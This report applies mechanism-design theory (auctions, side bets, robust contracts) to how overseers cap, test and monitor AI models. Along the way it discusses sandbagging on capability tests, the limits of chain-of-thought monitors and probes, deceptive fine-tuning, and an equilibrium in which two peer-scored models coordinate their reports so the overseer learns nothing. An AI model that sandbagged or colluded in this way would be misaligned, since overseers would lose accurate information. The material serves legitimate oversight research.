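# How much an oversight scheme may rely on knowing the model it oversees

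## What an overseer can know about a model, and a worked example

AI oversight means limiting and checking what an AI model does. It includes the tests a developer runs before release, the permissions a model gets when it runs code or spends money, and the monitoring of its work afterwards. The designer of an oversight scheme must decide how much to rely on knowledge of the particular model. An overseer that is confident a model cannot carry out long tasks unaided can skip checks that a more capable model would need. Alternatively, it can write rules that work whatever the model is like, and accept that they will be stricter than most models require.

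Economists have argued over the same choice since the 1980s in mechanism design, the theory of how to set rules for participants who have their own aims and know things the rule-maker does not. In 1981 Roger Myerson worked out which auction earns a seller the most on average. When the bidders differ, the seller needs a full probability distribution of what each would pay to run that auction. Robert Wilson objected in 1987 that designers cannot count on having such details, a criticism that Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2019), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design*, call widely accepted. The criticism does not settle what a designer with partial knowledge should do.

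### Oversight as a mechanism

A mechanism is a set of rules, fixed in advance, that determines agents' permissions, rewards or payments from what they report and do. Novikov's *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) defines a mechanism in general as the messages each participant may send and a function that turns those messages into an outcome. In a sealed-bid auction, the messages are bids and the outcome is a winner and a price. A release policy also fits the definition if a developer commits to giving a model internet access only after certain test results.

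*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) models the oversight of AI agents as a fixed order of events. First, the overseer commits to its rules. The model, which already has the aims and abilities that training gave it, then produces a report. Based on that report, the mechanism sets a schedule of rewards for possible actions. The model then learns more about its situation and acts. A prohibition is a reward of minus infinity, so the same framework covers both rewards in training and permissions in everyday use.

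Here, "report" means any behaviour the overseer looks at before deciding what to allow, including test scores, a request to approve a particular step, interview answers, a record from a trial period, and even conduct during training. The overseer controls what the model is permitted to do, not what it can do. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) calls these authorization and capability. Oversight works by authorizing less than the model is capable of, since a model may be able to do much that its overseer does not want it to do.

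An agent's type consists of the aims, abilities and information that matter to the designer and that the agent may know better than the designer does. Bergemann and colleagues define an AI model's type as the actions it can carry out, its preferences over outcomes, its beliefs about the state of the world, and the further information it will receive before acting. A preference can be shorthand for a stable pattern in what a system chooses, so the framework does not require any claim about the model's inner life.

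The overseer does not see the type directly. It may have a prior, a probability distribution over the types it may face, such as a belief that nine in ten models trained in a certain way will behave as intended. Economists have traditionally assumed that a designer can express all its uncertainty as a prior. *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting* (Carroll, 2018) surveys the literature on robust design, which leaves at least part of the uncertainty without probabilities. According to Novikov, a school of control theorists that V.N. Burkov founded in Moscow in 1969 also listed the possible types without assigning them probabilities, and judged each rule by its worst result across that list.

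Mechanisms differ in what they do with a prior, as a small pricing problem from Hartline's review *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (2026) illustrates. A seller has one item and one possible buyer, who values it at between 1 and, say, 100.

A prior-dependent mechanism has rules computed from a particular prior. The seller uses its prior over the buyer's value to pick the price that maximises price times the chance of a sale. If every value from 1 to 100 is equally likely, that price is 50 and average revenue is about 25. If the prior is wrong and the buyer's value is always below 50, the seller sells nothing.

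A prior-free mechanism uses no prior, and its designer judges it by its worst case. In this example, the seller should therefore charge 1. The item then always sells for 1, and no other rule guarantees more revenue. But the seller gives up 99 whenever the buyer would have paid 100.

A prior-independent mechanism is a single mechanism that achieves at least a known fraction of the prior-dependent optimum for every prior in a large class. The seller can achieve this by drawing its price at random from a suitable distribution weighted towards low prices. Whatever the distribution of values between 1 and 100, this random price earns at least 1/(1 + ln 100), or about 18%, of what the best price for that distribution would earn. When all values are equally likely, it earns about 9, compared with 25 for a price of 50 and 1 for a price of 1. Because it guarantees a fraction of the optimum rather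 than a fixed amount, its worst-case revenue is about 0.18, lower than the prior-free mechanism's 1.

In *Benchmark Design and Prior-independent Optimization*, Hartline, Johnsen and Li (2020) reserve "prior-free" for mechanisms that they compare with a benchmark on every input, and "prior-independent" for those whose average performance they compare with the optimum for each distribution. Hartline's newer term for the latter is "prior-robust". This report uses "prior-free" more broadly, for any mechanism that its designer builds without a prior and judges by the worst case.

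A guarantee is the worst result a mechanism can give over all the cases allowed for, so a mechanism that uses no prior can still rely on an assumption about which cases are possible. The seller that charges 1, for example, uses no probabilities, but it does use the knowledge that the buyer's value is at least 1. If the value might be 0.5, a sale is no longer guaranteed.

The same distinction applies to AI oversight. Tuned oversight uses rules or detectors fitted to known properties of one model, while model-independent oversight has a guarantee that holds whichever model it is applied to. Misspecification, the gap between what the designer assumes about the agent and what is true, can harm either approach, but tuned oversight makes more assumptions that could be wrong.

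### What overseers rely on today

Current practice draws on several properties of models:

- Limits on ability matter because developers tie safeguards to them, and Bergemann and colleagues quote policies of this kind from Anthropic (2024), Google DeepMind (2025) and OpenAI (2025), under which a model that reaches a danger threshold must meet stricter conditions before release.
- Readable reasoning lets a monitor follow the working that a model writes out before it answers or acts, although *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) points out that the path from internal computation to written reasoning to outside monitor has limits at each link.
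- Internal signals are patterns in a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output, from which small detectors called probes can recognise deceptive intent or high-stakes requests, often earlier and more cheaply than classifiers that read the text, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).
- Tendencies seen in tests are regularities in how a model behaves in staged situations, such as whether it deceives its users, and developers use them to choose the conditions of deployment.

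Each of these is only evidence about the model's type. A low score on a test of ability may reflect a real limit, or it may reflect sandbagging, where the model deliberately does worse than it could. Written reasoning may leave out part of what produced an action.

The properties also differ from one model to the next. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra is substantially better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without written reasoning, and better at controlling what it writes when it does reason in text. An overseer whose monitor has worked well on GPT-5.6's reasoning therefore has less reason to trust that monitor on Astra. Detectors of internal signals can also go stale after a model update, which *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) treats as a separate problem from their accuracy.

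An overseer that relies on these properties is like the seller who priced at 50. It has reasons to believe the model has them, and its rules work well if it does. But nobody has the numbers needed to calculate, for a real model, how well the rules would work if that belief is right or how badly they would work if it is wrong.

### A model with an unknown bias

Bergemann and colleagues use a simplified example in which every such number is available. The action is a number, such as the amount to spend on a task. The right action equals the state of the world, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The model sees the state. The overseer cannot make its rules depend on the state, so it cannot order the right action.

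The model's preferred action is the state plus a fixed amount b, its bias. With a bias of 1/4, it would spend 0.45 when the right amount was 0.2. The overseer's loss is the squared distance between the action taken and the right one, averaged over all states. Because the distance is squared, large errors add disproportionately more to the loss than small ones.

Two extreme policies serve as benchmarks. If the overseer lets the model choose every action, each action is off by b and the loss is b². If the overseer does not use the model, it has to fix one action for all states. The best choice is 1/2, the middle of the range, and the loss is 1/12.

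Between these extremes the overseer can set a cap c, the highest action it permits. In practice a cap might be a spending limit or a restriction on the tools a model may use. The model takes its preferred action when that lies below the cap, and otherwise takes the cap itself. Suppose the bias is 1/4 and the cap 0.7:

- When the state is 0.2, the model picks 0.45 and the cap makes no difference.
- When the state is 0.6, the model would pick 0.85 but has to stop at 0.7, which is closer to the right action.
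- When the state is 0.95, it again stops at 0.7, and now the action is too low by as much as the model's own choice would have been too high.
- When the state is 1, the cap makes things worse, with an error of 0.3 in place of 0.25.

A cap thus trades errors in the middle of the range against errors at the top.

The exact loss comes from adding up two groups of states. In states below c − b the cap does not bind and the error is b. These states make up a share c − b of the total, so they contribute (c − b)·b². In states above c − b the model is stuck at c, and integrating the squared distance from c to the state gives b³/3 + (1 − c)³/3. The sum, for any cap from b up to 1, is

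loss = c·b² + (1 − c)³/3 − 2b³/3.

Raising the cap increases the loss at the rate b², because the model takes its preferred action in more states. It also reduces the loss at the rate (1 − c)², because the model can go higher when a high action is right. These rates balance when 1 − c equals b, so the best cap for a known bias of up to 1/2 is 1 − b. An unbiased model gets a cap of 1, which never blocks the right action. A model with a bias of 1/4 gets a cap of 3/4, which lowers the loss from 0.0625 without a cap to about 0.042.

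At a bias of 1/2, the best cap is 1/2, and the model then takes the action 1/2 in every state. The overseer could have taken that action without the model, so in this example a model with a bias this large is of no use, however much information it has about the state.

Now suppose the overseer doesn't know whether the bias is 0 or 1/2. It tests the model, sees no sign of bias and sets the cap at 1. This is tuned oversight, and it amounts to a prior with all its weight on a bias of 0. If the bias is in fact 0, the loss is 0. If the bias is 1/2, the formula gives a loss of 1/4 + 0 − 1/12 = 1/6, twice the loss from leaving the model switched off.

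An overseer that looks only at the worst case sets the cap at 1/2. With a biased model, its loss is 1/12, the lowest possible with any cap. With an unbiased model, its loss is 1/24, because the cap blocks the right action in the upper half of the range. The table gives the average loss for each rule, where p is the chance that the bias is 1/2.

| Rule | Bias is 0 | Bias is 1/2 | Average, given p |
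|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 1, tuned to a bias of 0 | 0 | 1/6 | p/6 |
| Cap of 1/2, chosen for the worst case | 1/24 | 1/12 | (1 + p)/24 |
| Model not used, action fixed at 1/2 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 |

The lower cap guarantees a loss of at most 1/12, which is also the loss from not using the model. Having the model therefore doesn't improve this overseer's guarantee. The overseer still has reason to deploy it, because it cannot end up worse off and will halve its loss if the model turns out to be unbiased.

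Compared with a cap of 1/2, tuning the cap to a bias of 0 lowers the loss by a further 1/24 when the belief is right and raises it by 1/12 when the belief is wrong. Tuning is therefore better only if the belief is more than twice as likely to be right as wrong, which means the chance of bias must be below 1/3. Between 1/3 and 1/2, the tuned cap is still better than leaving the model unused, but the cap of 1/2 is better than both. Above 1/2, an overseer with the tuned cap would do better to switch the model off.

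The break-even probability of bias stays at 1/3 if the bad case is any bias b up to 1/2, with a cautious cap of 1 − b. Compared with that cap, tuning to a bias of 0 lowers the expected loss by b³/3 if the model is unbiased and raises it by 2b³/3 if the model is biased. A smaller b shrinks both amounts but leaves their ratio the same. The 1/3 figure depends on squared loss and equally likely states, so it shouldn't guide a real deployment, where one very bad action may outweigh any number of slightly poor ones.

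An overseer with a definite value for p, the chance of bias, also doesn't have to pick one of these two caps. If p is strictly between 0 and 1, some cap between 1/2 and 1 has a lower average loss than either, but the overseer has to commit to a value of p to find it.

The formula doesn't supply that value. An overseer might estimate it from how often earlier models with similar training turned out biased, from the model's own test results and written reasoning, or from the judgement of the people who built it. These sources can give very different numbers. At a chance of 5%, the tuned cap loses less on average than the cap of 1/2 (0.008 against 0.044), but at 50% it loses more (0.083 against 0.063).

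The main positions on tuned oversight differ on where such a probability comes from, and on whether anything an overseer can observe before deployment would support a figure as low as 5%. They also differ on whether an overseer should use the probability once it has one. An overseer may believe the chance of bias is 5% and still choose the cap of 1/2, because it does not trust its estimate enough to risk a loss of 1/6 on it.

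## The case for using everything known

An overseer that puts the chance of bias at 5% and still sets the cap at 1/2 pays for its caution. A Bayesian designer, one who gives every uncertainty a probability and picks the rule with the best average result, would call that price too high. In the worked example, where the bias is either 0 or 1/2, a cap c between 1/2 and 1 gives

average loss = p·(c/4 − 1/12) + (1 − c)³/3,

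which is lowest when 1 − c equals √p/2. A 5% chance of bias therefore calls for a cap of about 0.89. The average loss is then 0.0074, about a sixth of the loss with a cap of 1/2. Even at a 50% chance of bias, the best cap is about 0.65. Only an overseer that is certain of the bias should choose 1/2.

A Bayesian would therefore say that the cautious cap also reflects a prior, and an extreme one. An overseer that does not hold that prior has no reason to act as if it did. Extra information also cannot hurt a designer on average, by the designer's own beliefs, because the designer could always ignore it.

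Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, argued that sellers should use what they know when designing an auction. No auction can guarantee a seller the full value of its object under all circumstances, so in his view the seller "must make his best assessment of the probabilities" and choose the design with the highest expected utility. He accepted that bad assumptions produce bad designs, but he expected careful modelling, with checks on how sensitive the answer is to the assumptions, to raise average revenue.

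### Myerson's optimal auction

Suppose a seller has one object and two bidders. Each bidder knows its own value for the object, and the seller knows only how likely each value is. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's bid decides whether it wins but not what it pays, so it can do no better than bid its true value. If the two values are independent and equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, the seller's average revenue is the average of the lower value, which is 1/3. The higher value averages 2/3, so on average the winner keeps half of what the object is worth to it.

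Myerson first narrowed the search for the best auction to those in which bidders report their values and gain nothing by lying. The seller loses nothing by considering only these, because under any set of rules it could instead ask each bidder for its value and play that bidder's strategy on its behalf, with the same result.

Let Q(v) be the chance that a bidder with value v wins, and U(v) its average profit. If this bidder reports a lower value s, it wins as often and pays as much as an honest bidder with value s, but each win is worth v − s more to it. Its profit from the lie is U(s) + (v − s)·Q(s), and honesty requires U(v) to be at least as large. The same reasoning for a bidder with value s that reports v gives an upper limit, so

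(v − s)·Q(s) ≤ U(v) − U(s) ≤ (v − s)·Q(v).

Q therefore cannot fall as the value rises. Letting s approach v also shows that profit must grow with value at the rate Q(v).

The seller has to leave bidders this profit, or those with high values would hide them. If it lets bidders with value v win slightly more often, it collects v from them for each extra sale, but it must also leave more profit to every bidder with a higher value. Write F(v) for the chance that a value is at most v, and f(v) for the probability density at v. The seller's net gain per extra sale at v is the virtual value:

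φ(v) = v − (1 − F(v))/f(v).

If a bidder with the lowest possible value makes no profit, the seller's expected revenue equals the expected virtual value of the winner, counting zero when nobody wins. The seller therefore maximizes expected revenue by giving the object to the bidder with the highest virtual value, and keeping it if every virtual value is negative. The winner pays the lowest value it could have reported and still won. Bidders have no reason to misreport their values in this auction when φ rises with v, because higher values then win more often. For other distributions, Myerson first flattens the stretches where φ falls.

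When values are uniform between 0 and 1, F(v) is v and f(v) is 1, so the virtual value is 2v − 1. It is the same function for both bidders and turns positive at 1/2. The optimal auction is therefore a second-price auction with a reserve price of 1/2, a minimum below which the seller will not sell. Its revenue depends on how many bidders clear the reserve:

- With probability 1/4 neither does, and the seller earns nothing.
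- With probability 1/2 exactly one does, and it pays 1/2.
- With probability 1/4 both do, and the winner pays the lower of the two values, which then averages 2/3.

The total is 1/4 + 1/6 = 5/12, a quarter more than the 1/3 from an auction without a reserve. But the seller keeps the object a quarter of the time, even though both bidders would have paid something for it.

The prior matters more when the bidders differ. Suppose one bidder's value is uniform between 0 and 1 and the other's between 0 and 2. Their virtual values are 2v − 1 and 2v − 2, so a value of 0.8 from the first bidder beats a value of 1.2 from the second. The seller handicaps the bidder it expects to have the higher value, because that bidder has more to gain from understating it.

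A wrong prior does limited damage here. A seller that misjudges the distributions sets poor reserves or handicaps and loses revenue, but Myerson points out that bidders still have no reason to lie, as long as one bidder's information does not change what the object is worth to another.

### Side bets when values are correlated

Myerson's derivation assumes that bidders' values are independent. Brooks and Du (2025), in *Informational Robustness in Mechanism Design*, retell his account of how he settled on that assumption. In the late 1970s he ran three small examples on Northwestern University's mainframe. In the first two, the bidders' values were correlated, and the seller earned as much as if it had known them. In the third, the values were independent, and the seller earned less because it did not know them. He built his theory on the independent case and put a correlated example near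 the end of the paper.

In *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, Cremer and McLean (1988) worked out exactly when a seller can earn as much as if it knew every bidder's willingness to pay. In an example from Carroll, there is a 1/2 probability that two buyers share a single value, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Otherwise, they have independent values from the same range. Each buyer knows its own value but not which case holds.

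The seller asks for both values and sells to the buyer with the higher report, at the price that buyer reported. A coin flip settles ties. To take part, each buyer must also accept a side bet, in which it pays the seller 1 if the two reports differ and receives 1 if they match.

An honest buyer pays full value for the object and so makes no profit on it. Its report matches the other buyer's half the time, so the bet costs it nothing on average, and it is willing to take part.

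Suppose a buyer with value v reports a lower value s. If the other buyer is honest, the chance that the other buyer also reports exactly s is zero, so the liar is sure to lose 1 on the bet. The liar wins the object, and gains v − s, only if the values are independent and the other value lies below s, which has probability s/2. The average gain on the object is therefore s·(v − s)/2, which is at most 1/8, so lying loses the buyer at least 7/8 overall. A buyer who reports too high a value also loses the bet and risks overpaying. A stake just above 1/8 would be enough to keep both buyers honest.

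The seller therefore collects the higher value every time. That value averages 1/2 when the buyers share it and 2/3 when their values are independent, so revenue is 1/4 + 1/3 = 7/12. A plain second-price auction would earn 1/4 + 1/6 = 5/12, or about 0.417. If the seller used its knowledge only to choose a reserve price, the best reserve, 1/4, would raise revenue only to 27/64, or about 0.422, so nearly all the extra revenue comes from the bets.

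The bets work because buyers with different values have different beliefs about each other. A buyer with value 0.6 expects the other to report exactly 0.6 half the time, and no buyer with a different value expects that. With a fixed finite number of types and a prior that everyone shares, almost any correlation makes such bets possible. But Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, found that whether this holds so generally depends on which family of priors one considers.

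Carroll says that Cremer and McLean meant their result as a comment on how economists build models, not as a practical proposal. The seller must know how the buyers' values are correlated and be sure that the buyers share its view and have no further information about each other. The buyers must also be indifferent to risk. Even small errors in the assumed beliefs can spoil the bets, and Brooks and Du note that bets fitted to one set of beliefs do not carry over to other settings.

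The side bets also don't always add much revenue. In Myerson's correlated example, each of two bidders values the item at 10 or 100, and their values match two times in three. Side bets let the seller take the whole surplus, which averages 70. Without them, it can still average 66⅔ by refusing to sell for less than 100, and to choose that price it only needs to know the possible values and roughly how often a high one occurs.

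### Peer scoring among AI models

A designer of rewards for AI models escapes some of these difficulties, because rewards in training need not cost money and can be as large as the designer likes. Bergemann and colleagues use this freedom to extend the side bet from prices to behaviour. In their scheme, at least two models report their types, and the overseer scores each report by how well it predicts the other models' reports. If the overseer knows what each type believes about the other models, and no two types of the same model hold the same beliefs, the overseer can induce any behaviour the models are capable of.

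Each model's reward has two parts. The first is a multiple of a quadratic score, which the overseer computes from the beliefs of the type the model reports. The score is twice the probability that this type would assign to the other models' reports, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities it would assign. A model gets its highest average score by reporting the type whose beliefs it holds. The second part subtracts whatever a model of the reported type would gain from the action itself, so that an honest model no longer prefers one action to another. The overseer prohibits any action outside its plan.

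Lying lowers the average score by the squared distance between the true and the reported beliefs. A liar may still gain from the action, because the overseer has cancelled the wrong preferences. But that gain is bounded when there are finitely many types and actions, so multiplying the score by a large enough number makes lying a net loss. The closer two types' beliefs are, the larger that number must be.

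Bergemann and colleagues work through a case with two models, which can be pictured as reviewing code. A model is type L if it finds a flaw and type H if it doesn't. The code is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If it is safe, neither model finds a flaw. If it is unsafe, exactly one does, and each is equally likely to be the one. The human wants both models to approve safe code and reject unsafe code. Each model prefers to approve regardless, so left alone, both approve everything and are right half the time.

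A model that has found no flaw believes with probability 2/3 that the other has found none, while a model that has found one is certain that the other has not. A model that reports H (no flaw) scores 2·(2/3) − (4/9 + 1/9) = 7/9 if the other also reports H, and 2·(1/3) − 5/9 = 1/9 if the other reports L (a flaw). Reporting L scores 2 − 1 = 1 if the other reports H, and 0 − 1 = −1 if the other also reports L.

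| | Other model reports H | Other model reports L |
|---|---|---|
| Model reports H | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Model reports L | 1 | −1 |

If the other model is honest, a model of type H scores an average of (2/3)·(7/9) + (1/3)·(1/9) = 5/9 by telling the truth and 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 by claiming to have found a flaw. A model of type L scores 1 if it reports the flaw and 7/9 if it hides it. Honesty therefore scores 2/9 more for both types. The overseer orders approval only when both models report H, so its verdict is always right if both are honest. Because approval is worth the same to both types, a model gains nothing from the overseer's action by lying, and any positive multiple of the scores is enough to make honesty the better choice.

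The theorem on peer scoring guarantees only that honesty is one stable outcome, and this example has at least one other. Suppose one model always reports L and the other always reports H, whatever they find. The first scores 1 and would get 7/9 by switching, and the second scores 1/9 and would get −1, so neither has a reason to switch. The overseer learns nothing from their reports. It rejects all the code and is right half the time, as it would be without the scheme. Myerson found a similar problem in his correlated auction, where both bidders could always claim the low value, but he could remove it by changing the payments.

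The scheme also assumes that the overseer knows each type's beliefs, and nobody can yet read those beliefs off a language model. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) tests a version that does not require this knowledge. A separate "expert" model estimates how likely one model's answer is, given another's, and the overseer uses that estimate to compute scores. With Mistral-7B as the only expert and three sizes of Llama 3.1 as participants, larger models received higher average scores across 85 subject areas, and scores rose with accuracy. Bergemann and colleagues also report that, in this work, training on answers ranked by peer scores recovered most of the accuracy that deceptive fine-tuning had removed.

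These results support using peer scores to measure quality when nobody has the right answers. They are weaker evidence about honesty under pressure, because the Llama models in the size comparison were scored without any training to seek high scores. The comparison therefore cannot show whether a model that tried to exploit the scoring would succeed.

### Whether tuning pays in practice

Reserve prices are the part of this theory with the best field evidence. *Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions* (Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2023) describes a large experiment at Yahoo, which auctions the ads shown with its search results. Ostrovsky and Schwarz adapted the theory of optimal auctions to search advertising and used it to guide new reserve prices. Revenue then rose substantially, as the theory predicts.

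*Optimizing Reserve Prices in Display Advertising Auctions* reports a field experiment at another company, a major publisher, where reserve prices raised revenue by 35% compared with a reserve of zero. Because the baseline was zero, this figure overstates what a publisher would gain by replacing a crude reserve with a carefully fitted one. The experiment also found evidence that advertisers need a minimum number of views for their campaigns, a constraint that Myerson's model leaves out. The researchers responded as he recommended, by building a new model of bidding that includes it.

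Advertising suits the Bayesian designer unusually well. A publisher runs a huge number of auctions and soon sees what each reserve price earns, so it can correct a bad estimate. However, bidders who realise that their bids affect future reserve prices have a reason to distort those bids. An overseer deals with far fewer models than a publisher does auctions, and the failures it most wants to prevent may not occur while it is gathering data.

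Having less data matters less if a designer can get most of the benefit from a rough fit. In procurement, a well-studied case, a buyer wants a supplier to keep costs down but doesn't know what the supplier's costs would be without special effort. The optimal contract adjusts the supplier's incentive to every possible cost level. In *Simple Menus of Contracts in Cost-Based Procurement and Regulation*, Rogerson (2003) compared this contract with a choice between a fixed price and full reimbursement of whatever the supplier spends. If costs are uniformly distributed, offering that choice captures at least three-quarters of the gain that the optimal contract achieves over reimbursement alone.

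Suppose the supplier's cost without effort is equally likely to be anything between $10 million and $12 million, and that it can cut $2 million by making an effort it would pay $1 million to avoid. The cost of effort rises with the square of the cut. The buyer offers a choice between a fixed price of $10 million and full reimbursement. A supplier whose cost without effort is below $11 million takes the fixed price and makes the effort, because its spending and effort together then come to less than $10 million. Other suppliers choose reimbursement. Compared with always reimbursing, the buyer saves an average of $0.5 million in the half of cases where the supplier accepts the fixed price, or $0.25 million overall. The optimal contract would save a third of a million dollars, so offering these two options achieves three-quarters of the possible saving.

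The buyer still needs to know the range of costs and what effort can achieve to set the price at $10 million, but it can do without the more elaborate part of the optimal contract. Similarly, an overseer might get most of the value of knowing a model from one or two facts about it, if they are the right ones.

A simple menu's performance depends on the prior, though. Chu and Sappington (2007), in *Simple Cost-Sharing Contracts*, replaced the uniform distribution with others that make high costs more likely. In one case with a wide range of possible costs, Rogerson's menu captures less than 20% of the optimal gain. Replacing the fixed price with a contract that reimburses a set share of costs raises this to more than 80%. The revised menu secures more than 73% for every distribution in the family they study. It also has only two items, but the buyer has to choose the share as well as a lump-sum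 payment.

Rogerson's menu can also be justified with less reliance on the prior. In *Robustness of simple menus of contracts in cost-based procurement*, Garrett (2014) considered a buyer that does not know the supplier's preferences and wants to minimize its worst-case expected payment. Offering the same choice between a fixed price and reimbursement achieves this, and any other scheme that costs the buyer less for some preferences costs it more for others.

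## The case for relying only on what can be guaranteed

Garrett's buyer can justify its two-item menu without assigning probabilities to the supplier's possible preferences. More generally, a designer could choose rules by what they guarantee in every case it cannot rule out. Leonid Hurwicz, a founder of mechanism design, suggested this approach in 1972, as Brooks recounted in an August 2026 lecture. Hurwicz thought that an organizer that knew which environments were possible, but not how likely each was, might maximize its worst-case result. Economists took up his other suggestion, averaging over a prior, and largely ignored this one until the 2000s.

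### Wilson's criticism

Wilson made his 1987 objection in *Game-theoretic analyses of trading processes*, a chapter that examines, among other things, whether familiar auctions perform well across a wide range of settings. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The rules of an auction can be common knowledge because the auctioneer announces them. Wilson objected to theories that also treat one player's probabilities about another's preferences as common knowledge. He expected progress to come from "successive reductions in the base of common knowledge" that useful analysis requires.

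Wilson asked theorists for weaker assumptions but did not prescribe a type of mechanism. Later economists read him as calling for detail-free mechanisms, whose rules do not depend on the designer's beliefs about the participants. A second-price auction is detail-free without a reserve price but not with Myerson's reserve of 1/2, which is calculated from those beliefs. Wilson agreed with the spirit of this demand but was surprised to be credited with it.

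The two readings can lead to different designs. Even without assuming that beliefs are common knowledge, a theorist may find that the best mechanism depends on what the participants believe.

### Rules that work for any beliefs

Designers usually make a mechanism detail-free by giving every participant a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the others do. In a second-price auction, bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy, so the seller doesn't have to assume anything about what bidders believe about each other.

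Dominant strategies are not always available. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if voters can rank three or more outcomes in any order, essentially the only non-random voting rules that give every voter a dominant strategy are dictatorships. A designer who insists on dominant strategies may therefore have to give up outcomes that other designs could reach.

Bergemann and Morris (2005), in *Robust mechanism design*, asked when a rule that works for all beliefs has to rely on strategies of this kind. Carroll combines two of their examples into one. The first agent is of type X or Y, and the second is of type P or Q. If the first is X, the planner wants outcome a or b when the second is P, and a′ or b′ when the second is Q. If the first is Y, it wants c with P and c′ with Q. The agents' payoffs are:

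| | a | b | c | a′ | b′ | c′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, type X | 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| First agent, type Y | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second agent, type P | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Second agent, type Q | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

No rule with dominant strategies achieves what the planner wants. Type X can always get 0 by claiming to be Y, so the planner must give X outcome a when the second agent is P and outcome b′ when the second agent is Q. But then a second agent of type P that expects to face X gets 1 by being honest and 2 by claiming to be Q.

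The planner can succeed by letting the first agent pick one of the pairs {a, a′}, {b, b′} and {c, c′}, and then letting the second agent choose an outcome from that pair. In every pair, P prefers the unprimed outcome and Q prefers the primed one. Type Y picks the third pair. If type X believes it faces P with probability q, its expected payoff is 3q − 1 from the first pair, 2 − 3q from the second and 0 from the third. At least one of the first two payoffs is always 1/2 or more, so X never picks the third pair. The planner therefore gets an acceptable outcome for every q without knowing q, although which outcome it gets depends on q.

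The planner can do this because it accepts two outcomes whenever the first agent is X. Bergemann and Morris proved that the advantage disappears if the planner wants exactly one outcome for each combination of types, or if it can use unrestricted payments. In those settings, a rule that works for all beliefs must make honesty best for each agent whatever the others' types are, provided the others are honest. If agents know their own preferences, this means honesty must be a dominant strategy.

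The requirement is much harder to meet when one agent's information affects what another agent wants. Philippe Jehiel and colleagues showed in 2006 that in a broad class of such settings, the only rules that meet it are trivial ones that ignore what the agents know. An overseer of several AI models could face this problem if each model has seen a different part of the evidence about the same action.

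### Sharing output with an agent whose options are unknown

Rules that work for all beliefs still assume that the designer knows what the agents can do. In a 2015 model, Carroll dropped that assumption for a principal who hires a single agent. The principal knows some of the agent's possible actions, but the agent may have any number of others. The principal sees only the output, and evaluates each contract by the average profit it guarantees whatever those other actions are.

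Suppose one known action costs the agent $25 of effort and produces $100 on average. The principal offers the agent a share α of whatever it produces. The known action would then leave the agent with z = 100α − 25 on average. The agent may do something else, but only if that leaves it at least as well off. Effort never has a negative cost, so the agent's average pay must be at least z whatever it does. Average output must therefore be at least z/α, and the principal keeps

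(1 − α) · average output ≥ (1 − α)/α · z.

With a share of one half, z is $25, so average output is at least $50 and the principal keeps at least $25. No other share guarantees more in this example. In general, if the known action costs c and produces Y on average, the best share is √(c/Y).

A principal sure that the agent's only alternative is to do nothing would offer barely more than a quarter of the output and expect to keep almost $75. But z would then be close to zero, and so would the guarantee, because an agent that could produce one dollar without effort might prefer to do that.

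Other contracts link the two sides' interests less tightly. Suppose the known action produces $200 half the time and nothing otherwise, and the principal pays a $100 bonus whenever output reaches $100. The known action leaves the agent with $25 on average, just as a half share would. But if the agent also has an effortless way to produce exactly $100 30% of the time, it will choose that and earn $30 on average. The principal then pays out everything it receives. Carroll proved that no contract guarantees the principal more than the best linear one, provided that pay cannot be negative and neither side minds risk.

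The principal must also measure output correctly. If an overseer rewards a model with a share of measured output, it secures only a share of what it measures, which may differ from what it wants. Bergemann and colleagues leave robustness to what AI agents can do, in the spirit of Carroll's model, for future work.

Quotas offer a guarantee when the agent's preferences are not fully known. Carroll describes a 2014 model by Alexander Frankel in which a school does not know how generous a teacher is, but knows that the teacher prefers to give higher grades to better students. The school gets its best guarantee by telling the teacher how many of each grade to give.

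A quota can also remove the effect of the bias in the worked example, if the model has many tasks. Suppose it has nine and, after seeing all nine states, must use each of the actions 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9 exactly once. The bias raises every action the model would like to take by the same amount, so it doesn't affect how the model matches actions to tasks. The model gives the highest action to the task with the highest state, the second highest to the task with the second highest, and so on. With n tasks and evenly spaced actions, the average loss per task is 1/(6(n + 1)), whatever the bias. For nine tasks this is 1/60, compared with 1/12 for an overseer that doesn't use the model.

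The overseer still needs to know how the states are distributed and that the model's preferred action rises with the state. A model with the opposite preference would pair high actions with low states, causing a loss of about 0.28 per task, more than three times the loss from not using the model.

### Guarantee and potential

Brooks and Du define two quantities that can show when a guarantee cannot be improved. Both use the idea of an information structure, which describes what the agents know about the world and each other. The guarantee of a mechanism is the designer's lowest average payoff from it across all information structures and all equilibria (combinations of strategies in which no agent gains by changing its own). The potential of an information structure is the designer's highest average payoff in it across all mechanisms and equilibria.

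A designer who runs mechanism M under information structure I gets at least M's guarantee and at most I's potential, so no mechanism's guarantee can exceed any information structure's potential. A designer can therefore show that its mechanism has the highest possible guarantee by finding one information structure whose potential equals that guarantee. Brooks and Du find such pairs for several problems, including auctions of an object that is worth the same to every bidder.

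The same reasoning applies to caps in the worked example, with the unknown bias in place of unknown information and losses in place of payoffs. If the bias can be anything from 0 to 1/2, a cap of 1/2 keeps the average loss to at most 1/12. If the bias is 1/2, every set of permitted actions has an average loss of at least 1/12, even if the overseer knows the bias. So no way of restricting the model's actions on a single task has a better guarantee than a cap of 1/2.

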